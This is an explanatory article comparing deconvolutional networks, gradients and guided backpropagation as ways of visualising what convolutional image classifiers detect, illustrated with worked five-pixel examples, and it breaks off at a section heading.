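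Channel mixing, the last row of the table, means that a convolution adds up values from different feature maps. Springenberg and colleagues contrast this with pooling, which treats each map separately. If a unit adds one value from a map of vertical edges and one from a map of horizontal edges, an activation of 5 could come from 3 and 2, or from 5 and 0. Mixing gives a second-layer filter too many channels to display in colour, but mixing is still a weighted sum, like the first layer's sum of red, green and blue.

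### Backpropagation through max pooling

Backpropagation can pass through max pooling. Zeiler and Fergus trained their network by backpropagation, and it has max pooling after three of its five convolutional layers. The explanation people sometimes give for the difficulty, that max pooling blocks backpropagation, is therefore wrong.

The whole signal goes to the position that had the largest response. In image A, a signal of 1 at the first pooled value goes to response 2, and the filter then adds 1 to pixel 2 and −1 to pixel 3. In image B, the same signal goes to response 1, so the filter adds 1 to pixel 1 and −1 to pixel 2.

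The mistake may come from max pooling being, in Zeiler and Fergus's word, "non-invertible". Nobody can recover the pair (0, 3) from its maximum, 3. But backpropagation requires only the position of the maximum, which a program can record during the forward pass (in a deconvolutional network, these records are the switches). The positions can differ between images, so without an image the signal has no definite route down to the pixels.

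## How does a deconvolutional network trace an activation back through pooling?

A deconvolutional network uses the switches recorded for a particular image to carry a signal back through max pooling. Zeiler and Fergus attach it to a trained convolutional network. The deconvolutional network learns nothing and reuses the trained filters in reverse.

### The algorithm

1. Run the image through the convolutional network. In every max pooling step, store the position of the largest value in each window along with the value.
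2. Choose one activation and set all the others in its layer to zero.
3. Unpool, if the layer has pooling: put each value back at the position its switch records, and fill the rest of the window with zeros.
4. Rectify: set negative values to zero.
5. Apply the transposed filters, which add a copy of each filter, scaled by the signal, to the layer below.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each lower layer until the signal reaches the pixels.

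In Zeiler and Fergus's network, a signal from a fifth-layer feature map passes through five sets of filters but only two unpooling steps, because layers 3 and 4 have no pooling. The last unpooling step expands each map from 55 by 55 to 110 by 110, so it can fill at most 3,025 of the 12,100 positions.

Zeiler and Fergus rectify the signal on the way down because the feature maps being reconstructed are never negative. The rectifier acts on the descending signal itself, regardless of which ReLUs the image turned on. They also tried blocking the signal wherever the forward ReLU was off, but found the resulting pictures significantly less clear. They leave out contrast normalisation on the way down.

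As a result, the switches are the only part of the downward path that depends on the image. The filters are the same for every image, and doubling the starting activation only doubles the contrast of the projected picture.

### The five-pixel example with and without switches

In the five-pixel example, where the first-layer filter is (1, −1), image A (0, 3, 0, 2, 0) and image B (3, 0, 2, 0, 0) both give the second-layer unit an activation of 5. Both of the unit's weights are 1, so projecting this activation back puts a 5 in each of the two positions in the pooled map.

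| | Image A, with switches | Image B, with switches | Either image, equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal at the unit | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Signal in the pooled map | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| After unpooling | 0, 5, 0, 5 | 5, 0, 5, 0 | 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 |
| Projection | 0, 5, −5, 5, −5 | 5, −5, 5, −5, 0 | 2.5, 0, 0, 0, −2.5 |

For image A, the switches point to responses 2 and 4, so the projection has two bright-to-dark edges in the same places as image A's. In this example, the projection is five times the gradient, though the two don't match in every network.

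Without switches, a program could share each pooled value equally between its two positions. All four responses would then be 2.5. Pixel 2 receives 2.5 from response 2 and −2.5 from response 1, which cancel, and the same happens at pixels 3 and 4. Only the pixels at the two ends of the row are nonzero, so both edges are lost and the picture is the same for images A and B.

The rectifier changed nothing here because no signal was negative on the way down. If the unit's second weight were −1, image A would give an activation of 3 − 2 = 1, and the signals in the pooled map would be 1 and −1. The rectifier would set the −1 to zero, leaving a projection of (0, 1, −1, 0, 0), which shows the edge that excites the unit but not the one that inhibits it.

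A structure's strength in a projection only loosely reflects its contribution to the activation, although Zeiler and Fergus describe the structures as weighted by that contribution. In image A, the first edge contributed 3 to the activation and the second contributed 2, but both appear at the same strength in the projection because the unit's two weights are equal.

Despite its name, a deconvolutional network doesn't undo a convolution. Suppose we start from image A's pooled values, 3 and 2, instead of from the unit. Unpooling gives 0, 3, 0, 2, which happen to match the rectified responses exactly. The transposed filter then turns them into (0, 3, −3, 2, −2), which is not image A. Zeiler and Fergus wrote in their 2013 version that they use transposed filters to "invert" the convolution, and in 2014 they changed this to "approximately invert".

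### Origin in an unsupervised model

The name "deconvolutional network" comes from earlier work in which the downward network was the whole model. In *Deconvolutional Networks*, Zeiler, Krishnan and colleagues used the name for a model that learns without labels to build images out of features. That model had no pooling, but Zeiler, Taylor and Fergus (2011) added max pooling and the switches in *Adaptive Deconvolutional Networks for Mid and High Level Feature Learning*.

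Given an image *y*, the 2011 model searches for feature maps *z* that reproduce the image when sent down through the layers. From the second layer, the reconstruction is

ŷ = F₁U₁F₂z,

where F₁ and F₂ apply the filters and U₁ is the unpooling step. The search minimises

(λ/2)‖ŷ − y‖² + Σ|zᵢ|.

The first term penalises differences from the image, the second keeps most features at zero, and λ sets the balance between them. For fixed switches, U₁ is a matrix of ones and zeros, the transpose of the matrix that selects the largest values in pooling. So if pooling copies response 2 into the first pooled value, unpooling copies that value back to response 2. The path contains no rectifier, so it is linear when the switches are fixed, which makes the gradients needed for training easy to compute.

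The switches also let one feature adapt to many images, so the model did not need to learn a separate feature for every variant of a shape. Corners, junctions and object parts have far more variants than edges, which differ mainly in orientation and scale. Zeiler and colleagues show projections from a single fourth-layer feature map that reconstruct faces, a cougar, a sunflower and a schooner, among other things.

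They also tested what happens without the right switches, by reconstructing the image from the 25 strongest activations in a layer. The original switches gave sharp pictures. Sharing each value equally across its window, as in Lee, Grosse and colleagues' convolutional deep belief network, blurred them, and placing every value at the centre of its window made the shapes jitter. Both changes also made the reconstructions less useful for recognising objects.

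Zeiler's doctoral thesis, *Hierarchical Convolutional Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2014), explains why he moved from deconvolutional to convolutional networks. Storing the feature maps and pooling settings for millions of images would have taken too much memory, and AlexNet had just performed impressively on ImageNet. The change was easy because the forward pass of either kind of network is the backward pass of the other, so he could use deconvolutional networks to examine convolutional ones.

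### Max pooling and average pooling compared

The loss of edges in the five-pixel example also appears in a trained network. In *Stochastic Pooling for Regularization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) trained small networks, each with three convolutional layers but a different type of pooling. They projected the third-layer activations for a photograph of a horse back to pixels. The resulting picture showed many of the photograph's edges with max pooling but had no discernible structure with average pooling.

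Average pooling has no switches, so the downward path is the same for every image. Only the strengths of the third-layer activations can carry information about the horse into the picture. But Zeiler and Fergus trained each network separately, so the filters differed too, and we can't tell from this comparison alone whether pooling caused the whole difference.

Stochastic pooling, their third type, gives better evidence. It picks one value from each window at random, with a probability proportional to the value's size. In a window holding 0, 1, 2 and 5, the 5 has a 5/8 chance of being picked and the 0 is never picked. Unpooling then uses the positions of the picked values as switches. When Zeiler and Fergus repeated the random draw, the pictures resembled the one from max pooling, with small local distortions. When they gave every position in a window the same chance, almost all the structure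 disappeared, especially if they did this in the lower layers.

Both cases used the same filters, so the positions must matter a great deal. They may not explain the entire loss, because unpooling reuses positions picked in the forward pass, and picking weak values there would also have changed the third-layer activations. Zeiler and Fergus also judged all these pictures by eye, from a single photograph. Still, if the outline of the horse comes largely from recorded positions, a clear projection may reflect the input image more than what the units detect.

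### What the ImageNet pictures showed

For their ImageNet network, Zeiler and Fergus displayed a random selection of feature maps from layers 2 to 5. They searched the validation set, 50,000 photographs held back from training, for the nine strongest activations of each map. They projected each activation separately and printed the projections next to the image patches that had produced the activations. Nine projections give some idea of how much the pattern that excites a map can vary, which a single projection can't show.

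In layer 2, the projections showed corners and other combinations of edges and colours. Layer 3 showed text and textures such as mesh. Layer 4 was more class-specific, with one map for dog faces and another for birds' legs. Layer 5 showed whole objects, such as keyboards and dogs, in widely varying poses.

The nine image patches for one feature map in layer 5 seemed to have little in common, but their projections highlighted the grass in the background, not the objects in front. Projections could also exaggerate parts of the image that help distinguish classes, such as the eyes and noses in the dog-face map.

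Zeiler and Fergus also used the method during training, projecting the strongest activation of selected feature maps at intervals from the first pass through the training images to the 64th. The lower layers settled within a few passes, while the upper layers took 40 to 50 to develop. Some pictures changed abruptly between passes because a different training image now produced the strongest activation, so a sudden change in the picture is weak evidence that the filter changed suddenly.

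### The occlusion check

To check that the projections correspond to what drives a feature map, Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across a photograph, covering one part at a time. At each position, they recorded the probability the network gave to the correct class and the total activation of the layer 5 feature map that had responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph.

In a photograph of a Pomeranian, the projection showed the dog's face. Covering the face with a square made the activation fall sharply and lowered the probability of "Pomeranian". When the square covered the face but left a ball visible, the network's top answer became "tennis ball".

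The other two photographs showed that the strongest feature map doesn't always determine the classification. For a photograph labelled "car wheel", the strongest map responded to text on the car, but the class probability depended most on the wheel. For an Afghan hound photographed with people, the strongest map responded to faces, but the probability depended on the dog. The classifier uses many feature maps, so a projection from one of them doesn't explain the network's answer.

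Three photographs are too few to support Zeiler and Fergus's conclusion that the check validates their other projections. The check also tests only whether the projection marks the right place. A method that copied the dog's face from the photograph would pass, even if the copy included details that have no effect on the feature map.

### Using the pictures to redesign the network

Zeiler and Fergus gave the first layer smaller filters and a shorter stride because AlexNet's second-layer projections showed aliasing and because its first-layer filters covered very coarse and very fine detail but little in between. Zeiler and Fergus also lengthened the second layer's stride from 1 to 2, which keeps the later feature maps at 13 by 13.

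The new network made fewer errors on the validation images. Its top-5 error, the share of images for which the correct class is not among the network's five best guesses, was 16.5%, down from 18.1%. Its top-1 error, which counts only the best guess, was 38.4%, down from 40.5%.

Zeiler reports that giving layers 3 to 5 more feature maps improved AlexNet almost as much, even with its original first layer, including the stride that caused the aliasing. Zeiler and Fergus also tried both changes together.

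| First layer | Feature maps in layers 3, 4 and 5 | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 × 11, stride 4 | 384, 384, 256 | 40.5% | 18.1% |
| 7 × 7, stride 2 | 384, 384, 256 | 38.4% | 16.5% |
| 11 × 11, stride 4 | 512, 1,024, 512 | 38.3% | 16.4% |
| 7 × 7, stride 2 | 512, 1,024, 512 | 37.5% | 16.0% |

The new first layer lowered the top-5 error by 1.6 points in the narrower network but by only 0.4 points in the wider one, and chance in training could account for some of that smaller drop. The projections revealed a real fault, and fixing it probably helped. But the 1.6-point drop doesn't measure how much harm the aliasing did, because a network that still had AlexNet's first layer reached nearly the same error.

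### The limits Zeiler and Fergus conceded

Zeiler and Fergus acknowledge that a projection resembles a small piece of one image, because the switches are specific to that image. Nine projections show examples of what excites a feature map, but they don't provide a rule for combining them into one picture.

A projection of a dog's face comes from a real photograph of a dog, with some parts strengthened and others left out. It is not a sample from the model, because a classification network has no process for generating new images and is not trained to reproduce existing ones.

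The published version of the paper adds that the method shows only one activation at a time, not the joint activity of a layer. Many units in a deep network respond to the same object, so the strongest one may represent only a small part of the information that the next layer receives.

### Projecting a whole layer: AlexNet and VGG

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Visualizing and Comparing Convolutional Neural Networks*, addressed this last limit by keeping all of a layer's activations and projecting them down together. For the five-pixel picture (0, 3, −3, 2, −2), the projection then starts from both pooled values, so the stronger response produces the stronger edge, unlike when the signal started from the second-layer unit.

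They compared a version of AlexNet without its normalisation layers to VGG-16, both trained on ImageNet. AlexNet has five convolutional layers, while VGG-16 has thirteen, all with 3 by 3 filters. On a single central crop of each validation image, AlexNet's top-1 error was 42.6% and VGG-16's was 29.5%.

In VGG, unrelated parts of the photograph faded in higher layers, and the last layer's projection kept only the parts most useful for classification. These parts were not always on the labelled object. For a photograph labelled "mousetrap", the projection kept the head of a mouse, which Yu and colleagues attribute to mice and mousetraps often appearing together in photographs.

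AlexNet's last convolutional layer kept more of the background than VGG's did, and Yu and colleagues write that this often disturbs AlexNet's predictions. They also found that a larger share of activations were zero in VGG's upper layers than in AlexNet's, which they take as a sign that VGG is better at removing irrelevant information.

The count is not fully independent of the pictures, because a layer with more zeros sends fewer signals down and its projection will tend to be emptier whatever those signals represent. The claim that background disturbs AlexNet's predictions also needs a direct test, such as covering the background and seeing whether the predictions improve. Yu and colleagues credit VGG's greater depth, but the networks also differ in their filters and pooling. VGG pools five times over non-overlapping 2 by 2 windows, while AlexNet pools three times, so the two projections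 follow different sets of switches and might look different even if both layers held the same information about the background.

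## How do the gradient, the deconvolutional network and guided backpropagation differ?

A month after Zeiler and Fergus presented the deconvolutional network, Simonyan and colleagues showed that it computes almost the same thing as the gradient. Both methods send a signal from one unit down to the pixels, and they differ only in how they handle that signal at a ReLU. Guided backpropagation, which Springenberg and colleagues introduced in 2014, combines the two ways of handling it.

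### One operation at a time

For a convolution with filter *K*, the gradient and the deconvolutional network both compute

signal below = signal above ∗ K̂,

where ∗ stands for convolution and K̂ is the flipped filter. This is the transposed convolution.

For max pooling, both send the whole signal to the position that held the largest value, which the deconvolutional network reads from its switch.

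At a ReLU, the gradient computation passes the signal back if the ReLU's input was positive in the forward pass. The deconvolutional network passes the signal back if the signal itself is positive, regardless of that input.

Backpropagation and the deconvolutional network also differ in two smaller ways. Backpropagation starts with a signal of 1 and the deconvolutional network starts with the unit's activation, but this changes only the contrast of the picture. The deconvolutional network skips contrast normalisation, whereas backpropagation differentiates it. In *Salient deconvolutional networks*, Mahendran and Vedaldi compared both treatments of normalisation in AlexNet and found little difference between the pictures.

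Neither the gradient nor the deconvolutional network is a special case of the other, because they treat the ReLU differently. Simonyan and colleagues conclude that the gradient generalises the deconvolutional network because the gradient also works for units in fully connected layers, but Springenberg and colleagues later used the deconvolutional network on a fully connected layer too.

### Three rules for the ReLU

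Let *z* be the number that entered a ReLU on the way up and *s* the signal that reaches it on the way down. Write 1(…) for a factor that is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. The ReLU then passes down

- s × 1(z > 0) for the gradient,
- s × 1(s > 0) for the deconvolutional network,
- s × 1(z > 0) × 1(s > 0) for guided backpropagation.

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) calls the factor that depends on *z* the forward ReLU and the factor that depends on *s* the backward ReLU. Guided backpropagation uses both factors.

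| Input *z* | Signal *s* | Gradient | Deconvolutional network | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Zeiler and Fergus used the backward ReLU to keep the reconstructed maps non-negative, but Springenberg and colleagues added it to the gradient to block negative signals. These signals mark units that lower the activation being explained, so blocking them leaves only units that raise it.

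The deconvolutional network and guided backpropagation are easy to program because they change only one step of ordinary backpropagation. Facebook's *Source code for torchray.attribution.guided_backprop* redefines only the backward step of the ReLU. Captum, a library for explaining PyTorch networks, implements the deconvolutional network in the same way. However, according to Captum's *Deconvolution* documentation page, the new rule takes effect only where the network's code defines the ReLU as a module. A ReLU called as a plain function keeps the ordinary rule, so a user who misses this may publish an ordinary gradient labelled as a deconvolution result.

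### The rules on five pixels

The table compares the rules on the five-pixel network, which has a first-layer filter of (1, −1) and two pooling windows. Every method starts with a signal of 1. If two values in a pooling window are equal, the switch records the position of the first.

| | Inhibiting edge | Empty window | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-layer weights | 1, −1 | 1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| Second-layer bias | 0 | 0 | 3 |
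| Image | 0, 3, 0, 2, 0 | 0, 3, 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 3, 1, 2 |
| Responses before the ReLU | −3, 3, −2, 2 | −3, 3, −1, −1 | −1, −2, 2, −1 |
| Pooled values | 3, 2 | 3, 0 | 0, 2 |
| Activation | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Gradient | 0, 1, −1, −1, 1 | 0, 1, −1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, −1, 1, 0 |
| Deconvolutional network | 0, 1, −1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, −1, 0 | 1, −1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0, 1, −1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, −1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

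In the inhibiting-edge column, the edge at pixels 4 and 5 lowers the activation. The gradient shows this edge in reverse, dark and then bright, because weakening the edge would raise the activation. For example, raising pixel 5 from 0 to 0.1 increases the activation from 1 to 1.1. The deconvolutional network and guided backpropagation leave pixels 4 and 5 blank.

The image in the empty-window column gets brighter from pixel 3 to pixel 5, so responses 3 and 4 are both negative and the ReLU sets them to zero. The switch for that window still records a position, and the deconvolutional network sends a signal there. This signal draws a false bright-to-dark edge at pixels 3 and 4, where the image goes from dark to bright, and cancels the dark half of the real edge at pixel 3. If the switch recorded the second position instead, the picture would be (0, 1, −1, 1, −1), with a false edge at pixels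 4 and 5. The gradient and guided backpropagation avoid this mistake because they block the signal at any ReLU that output zero.

All three pictures differ when an inhibiting edge and an empty window occur together. The deconvolutional network's picture shows only an edge that isn't in the image. Guided backpropagation's picture is blank, even though the activation is positive and depends on pixels 3 and 4.

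Rectified responses are never negative, so if any response in a window is positive, the largest one is positive and the switch points to a ReLU that was on. Nie and colleagues explain that the switches therefore have much the same effect as the forward ReLU. They suggest that the exceptions, windows with no positive response, may cause the texture-like patterns in the deconvolutional network's pictures.

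Layers without pooling have no switches, so the deconvolutional network has no record of which ReLUs were off in layers 3 and 4 of Zeiler and Fergus's network. VGG-16 has even more layers without pooling. The missing record may be one reason why Mahendran and Vedaldi found that adding the forward ReLU made the deconvolutional network's pictures much sharper, especially in deep layers and deeper networks.

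### What a backward ReLU removes

Of the three methods, only the gradient correctly predicts how the activation responds to a small change in a pixel. Springenberg and colleagues write that the other two compute an "imputed" version of the gradient rather than the true one.

*Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals* (2025) applies guided backpropagation to heart recordings and describes it as focusing on features that positively influence the network's activation. That is roughly right, but the method misses any positive influence that works by suppressing an inhibitor. Suppose a pixel excites unit *g* with a weight of 1, *g* inhibits unit *h* with a weight of −1, and *h* inhibits the chosen unit with a weight of −1, with biases that keep all the ReLUs on. Brightening the pixel raises *g*, which lowers *h*, which raises the chosen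 unit. The gradient is 1 × (−1) × (−1) = 1. In guided backpropagation, the signal reaching *h* is −1, so the ReLU blocks it and the pixel gets 0.

The backward ReLU makes the projected image clearer by removing negative signals. A negative signal draws a filter with light and dark swapped. A deep unit sends down many positive and negative signals, so in the gradient, normal and inverted copies of the filters overlap and partly cancel.

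Mahendran and Vedaldi tried all eight combinations of three choices on a photograph of a trilobite: whether to use the forward ReLU, whether to use the backward ReLU, and whether to unpool with switches or to the centre of each window. The edges in the photograph appeared only with the backward ReLU. The forward ReLU made the pictures much sharper, and switches helped only slightly. They judged this by eye, but their supplement has more examples.

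The gradient can still help locate an object. Simonyan and colleagues turned it into a saliency map by taking, for each pixel, the largest absolute value across the three colour channels. This discards the signs, so a gradient of (0, 1, −1, −1, 1) becomes (0, 1, 1, 1, 1). They then estimated the object's colours from the 5% of pixels with the highest saliency, and the background's colours from the 30% with the lowest. An existing segmentation program used these colours to separate the object from the background, and they drew a box around the object.

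Simonyan and colleagues' gradient-based method had a top-5 error of 46.4% in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, compared to 29.9% for the winner. The winner's system was trained on object locations, unlike theirs. Their result suggests that even a noisy gradient contains a fair amount of information about location.

Grün and colleagues compared the methods on two photographs, of an indigo bunting and a saxophone, and found that guided backpropagation gave the sharpest pictures. They then applied it to four networks, with top-1 errors ranging from 41.8% (AlexNet) to 23.4% (ResNet-101). Networks with lower error gave more sharply focused pictures, which they say helps in understanding why some networks perform better. But the networks also differ in depth, filters and pooling, all of which affect the projection back to pixels. With only two photographs, we can't tell whether the sharper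 focus comes from these differences or from what the networks learned.

### Replacing pooling with convolution

If max pooling were the main reason why deep units have no fixed picture, a network without it should be easier to visualise. Springenberg and colleagues built such a network. They first had to show that it classified images well, because visualisations of a poor classifier would matter less.

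They began with three networks, A, B and C, for CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs 32 pixels across in ten classes. Each base network has two max pooling layers. They trained three variants of each:

- The strided variant drops the pooling layers and lengthens the stride of the convolution before each one.
- The all-convolutional variant replaces each pooling layer with a 3 by 3 convolution of stride 2, followed by a ReLU.
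- The control adds an equally large convolution before each pooling layer but keeps the pooling, so it has as many weights as the all-convolutional variant.

| Error on CIFAR-10 | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base network, with pooling | 12.47% | 10.20% | 9.74% |
| Strided | 13.46% | 10.98% | 10.19% |
| All-convolutional | 10.30% | 9.10% | 9.08% |
| Control, with pooling | 10.21% | 9.33% | 9.31% |

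The best all-convolutional network has an error of 9.08%, compared to 9.74% for its base network, but it also has about 1.4 million weights instead of 1.3 million. The control, which has the same number of weights and keeps pooling, has an error of 9.31%, so most of the improvement comes from the extra layers. The remaining difference is 23 of the 10,000 test images, and in network A the control was slightly better. Replacing max pooling with a learned layer therefore seems to make little difference on this dataset, although simply removing pooling made all three networks worse.

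Springenberg and colleagues then trained a larger all-convolutional network, with twelve convolutional layers, on ImageNet. It had about a sixth as many weights as AlexNet and a top-1 error of 41.2%, compared to the 40.7% reported for AlexNet. They did not train a matching ImageNet network with pooling, so this result is weaker evidence about pooling than the CIFAR-10 comparison. The network averages its final feature maps over all positions, but this doesn't make the path to the pixels depend on the image.

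### Visualising the all-convolutional network

Without max pooling, the deconvolutional network needs no switches, so it produces a single picture for each filter. In the ImageNet network, these pictures were clear only in the first three layers. The usual Gabor filters appeared in the third layer rather than the first.

Springenberg and colleagues attribute the deconvolutional network's failure in higher layers to invariance, since no single image activates those units most strongly. This is plausible, but the failure alone doesn't prove it. The deconvolutional network doesn't use information about which ReLUs were on, so it could produce a poor picture even for a unit that one image clearly activates most strongly. Simonyan and colleagues' optimised class images, which need no input photograph, test the idea more directly. The failure does show that removing max pooling is not enough to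 make the deconvolutional network work in higher layers.

Guided backpropagation gave clear pictures in the same network, including its last layers. Springenberg and colleagues suggest that the pattern of active ReLUs takes the place of the switches. We can see how in the five-pixel network if we replace pooling with a stride of 2, so that the second-layer unit adds responses 1 and 3. For the image (3, 0, 0, 2, 0), those responses are 3 and −2. The ReLU sets the −2 to 0, so the unit's activation is 3.

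For this image, the deconvolutional network produces (1, −1, 1, −1, 0), ignoring scale. This pattern includes a bright-to-dark edge at pixels 3 and 4, which the image doesn't have. The network would produce the same pattern for any other image that activates the unit. Guided backpropagation blocks the signal at response 3 and produces (1, −1, 0, 0, 0), which marks only the edge that is in the image.

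To compare the methods with and without switches, Springenberg and colleagues replaced the strides in the trained ImageNet network with 2 by 2 max pooling. They then projected the strongest activations in the highest layers back to pixels. Guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without switches, but the deconvolutional network failed completely without them.

The network was trained without max pooling, though, and they acknowledge that adding it afterwards may have put the deconvolutional network at a disadvantage. So they also visualised units in the last fully connected layer of CaffeNet, a version of AlexNet trained with max pooling from the start, and guided backpropagation still gave cleaner pictures.

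The CaffeNet check addresses the objection about training, but it doesn't show how much switches matter in a network trained with pooling. Mahendran and Vedaldi provide some evidence with their trilobite pictures, which come from a network trained with max pooling. When they used both the forward and the backward ReLU and sent every signal to the centre of its pooling window, the structure of the photograph was still clear. They considered the result arguably crisper than the deconvolutional network's picture with switches.

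This also explains why the outline of Zeiler and Fergus's horse almost vanished when they chose the pooling positions at random. Their method lacked the forward ReLU, which can keep edges visible in a picture even without the switches.

### A softer rule

A ReLU doesn't have to pass either all of the signal or none of it. Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, keep the sign of the signal, as the gradient does, but replace the factor 1(z > 0) with a smooth one. They motivate this by imagining small random variations in *z*, with a standard deviation of σ. The ReLU would then be on with probability Φ(z/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so on average it would pass

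s × Φ(z/σ).

In the backward pass, the softened ReLU gate passes half the signal at z = 0, about 84% at z = σ, and about 16% at z = −σ. Max pooling is softened too, so positions other than the largest can receive some of the signal. The forward pass doesn't change, so the network's output stays the same.

Satkiewicz and colleagues replaced gradients with these softened signals in four visualisation methods, including the plain gradient picture. For two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and VGG-11, the softened version scored better in 33 of 40 comparisons on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The scores measured, among other things, whether a picture stays stable under small changes to the image, marks the right object and predicts changes in the network's output.

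An altered gradient can predict changes better than the exact one because the exact gradient is reliable only for changes small enough to leave the same ReLUs on and the same pooling positions largest, and the tests can make larger changes. The smooth factor partly allows for ReLUs that are about to switch on or off. Satkiewicz and colleagues compare their method with several established alternatives but not with guided backpropagation, so their scores don't show whether softening the forward ReLU works better than adding a backward one.

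## Do back-projected pictures show what a unit detects or redraw the image?

The backward ReLU sharpens a back-projected picture, but the sharp edges may come from the photograph rather than the unit. If so, guided backpropagation and the deconvolutional network would produce much the same picture whichever unit was projected back. Mahendran and Vedaldi tested this in 2016 and gave a "partially negative" answer to whether such pictures help to visualise units.

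### What the forward pass supplies

A back-projection starts from a chosen unit and uses what the program recorded while the photograph passed up through the network. Mahendran and Vedaldi call this record the bottleneck information. It consists of the max pooling switches and the ReLU mask, whose ones and zeros mark which ReLUs were on. The deconvolutional network uses only the switches, while the gradient and guided backpropagation also use the mask. Mahendran and Vedaldi's combined method, DeSaliNet, has the same ReLU rule as guided backpropagation.

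The record of switches can hold far more information than the choice of unit. Picking one of 1,000 classes takes about 10 bits. The first pooling layer of Zeiler and Fergus's network has 290,400 switches, each with nine possible positions, so together they could hold up to 920,000 bits. The photograph takes 1.2 million bits, at 8 bits per color value.

The photograph also gives evidence of what the unit detects before any back-projection, because Zeiler and Fergus searched for the photographs that activated each feature map most strongly. A map that detects dog faces will therefore come with photographs of dogs. A back-projection that drew the dog's face for every unit would still look right for this map.

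### One photograph, several units

To test how much the starting signal affects the picture, Mahendran and Vedaldi passed a photograph of a house through AlexNet and changed only that signal, keeping the switches and masks fixed. At both the last pooling layer and the class scores at the top of the network, they started from the most active unit, then from another unit chosen at random, then from a random positive mixture of all the units. The pictures barely changed with any of the three back-projection methods, and they changed least when the signal started from the class scores.

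The answer was only partly negative because the gradient and guided backpropagation emphasised foreground objects. But they emphasised whatever object the network had detected, whichever class was chosen. The deconvolutional network's pictures from the top layers were nearly uniform across the photograph.

A segmentation test on 4,276 photographs supports this. Mahendran and Vedaldi used three methods to make pictures for the highest class score in AlexNet, then gave the pictures to a program that separates objects from backgrounds. They scored each result by dividing the area it shared with the object's true outline by the total area the two shapes covered. The gradient scored 57.1%, guided backpropagation 55.6% and the deconvolutional network 48.3%. When the program was given a fixed blob instead of a picture, it scored 46.3%. Only 215 of the 445 object categories in the test were among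 the network's training classes, so the gradient and guided backpropagation often found objects for which the network had no class.

Mahendran and Vedaldi also measured how much information the record contains about the photograph by training networks to reconstruct the photograph using the record. The reconstruction error was 36% lower with the switches alone than with the masks alone. With both, it was 15% lower than with the switches alone. The switches therefore contain more information about the photograph than the masks do, even though the masks did more to sharpen the back-projected pictures.

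Mahendran and Vedaldi compare the record held in switches and masks to the phase in a Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has a strength and a phase, which sets where its peaks fall. If we replace the strengths with random numbers but keep the phases, the edges of the image remain recognisable. Switches and masks likewise record where filters responded but not how strongly. When Mahendran and Vedaldi started guided backpropagation and the deconvolutional network from random positive signals, the results resembled an image with its original phases and random strengths.

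### How random filters redraw a patch

Nie and colleagues explained in 2018 how guided backpropagation can redraw an image even in an untrained network. Their simplest network has one convolutional layer, a ReLU, and a fully connected layer that produces the class scores. They draw every weight from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation *c*.

For an image patch *y*, guided backpropagation adds up the filters that responded positively to *y* and have a positive weight in the chosen class score. The sum points towards *y* for the following reasons:

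1. Each filter is the sum of a part that points along the patch (or directly away from it) and a part at right angles to it.
2. Only the part along the patch affects the response, so the forward ReLU keeps exactly those filters whose part along the patch is positive.
3. Among the filters it keeps, the parts at right angles point in all directions equally often, so they cancel.
4. The parts along the patch all point the same way, so they add up.

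If we count the filters that are off as zero, the average is

(c / √(2π)) × y / ‖y‖,

or about 0.4*c* times the patch scaled to a length of 1. The weights in the class score are independent of the filters, and the backward ReLU removes the negative ones. Those that remain change the contrast but not the direction. Guided backpropagation therefore redraws every patch in its place, and the overlapping patches add up to roughly the original image, whichever class we choose. Because it scales all patches to the same length, dark or faint patches come out stronger than they were.

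A two-pixel patch, (2, 1), and eight filters of about equal length can illustrate the averaging. The filters are spread evenly around the circle: (1.4, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1.4), (−1, 1), (−1.4, 0), (−1, −1), (0, −1.4) and (1, −1). Four of them respond positively to the patch: (1.4, 0) with 2.8, (1, 1) with 3, (0, 1.4) with 1.4 and (1, −1) with 1. These four filters add up to (3.4, 1.4), which is close to 1.7 times the patch, (3.4, 1.7).

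Now suppose two classes, P and Q, give these four filters opposite weights.

| | Class P | Class Q |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of the four active filters | 1, −1, 1, −1 | −1, 1, −1, 1 |
| Class score | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Gradient | −0.6, 1.4 | 0.6, −1.4 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1.4, 1.4 | 2, 0 |

Any change that raises P's score lowers Q's, and the two gradients are exact opposites. Guided backpropagation still gives both classes a picture that points in roughly the same direction as the patch, at angles of 18 and 27 degrees from it. With hundreds of random filters instead of eight, both angles would shrink towards zero.

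The gradient does not redraw the patch, because it keeps the negative weights. In a random network, negative weights are as common as positive ones, so the active filters cancel and leave noise. The deconvolutional network also gives noise in a random network, because without the forward ReLU it includes filters that did not respond to the patch. Filters from all directions then cancel, as in the example, where the eight filters add up to (0, 0).

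With max pooling, the deconvolutional network also recovers the image, because the switches largely make up for the missing forward ReLU. The recovery is imperfect no matter how many filters there are.

The number of filters needed for a good recovery grows in proportion to *p*/ε², where *p* is the number of weights in a filter and ε is the error we accept. For 3 by 3 filters over three colour channels, *p* is 27, and Nie and colleagues estimate that around a thousand filters bring the error below 0.1. In a fully connected layer, every unit has a weight for each of the 150,528 pixel values, so the same formula gives about 15 million units.

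### From random to trained networks

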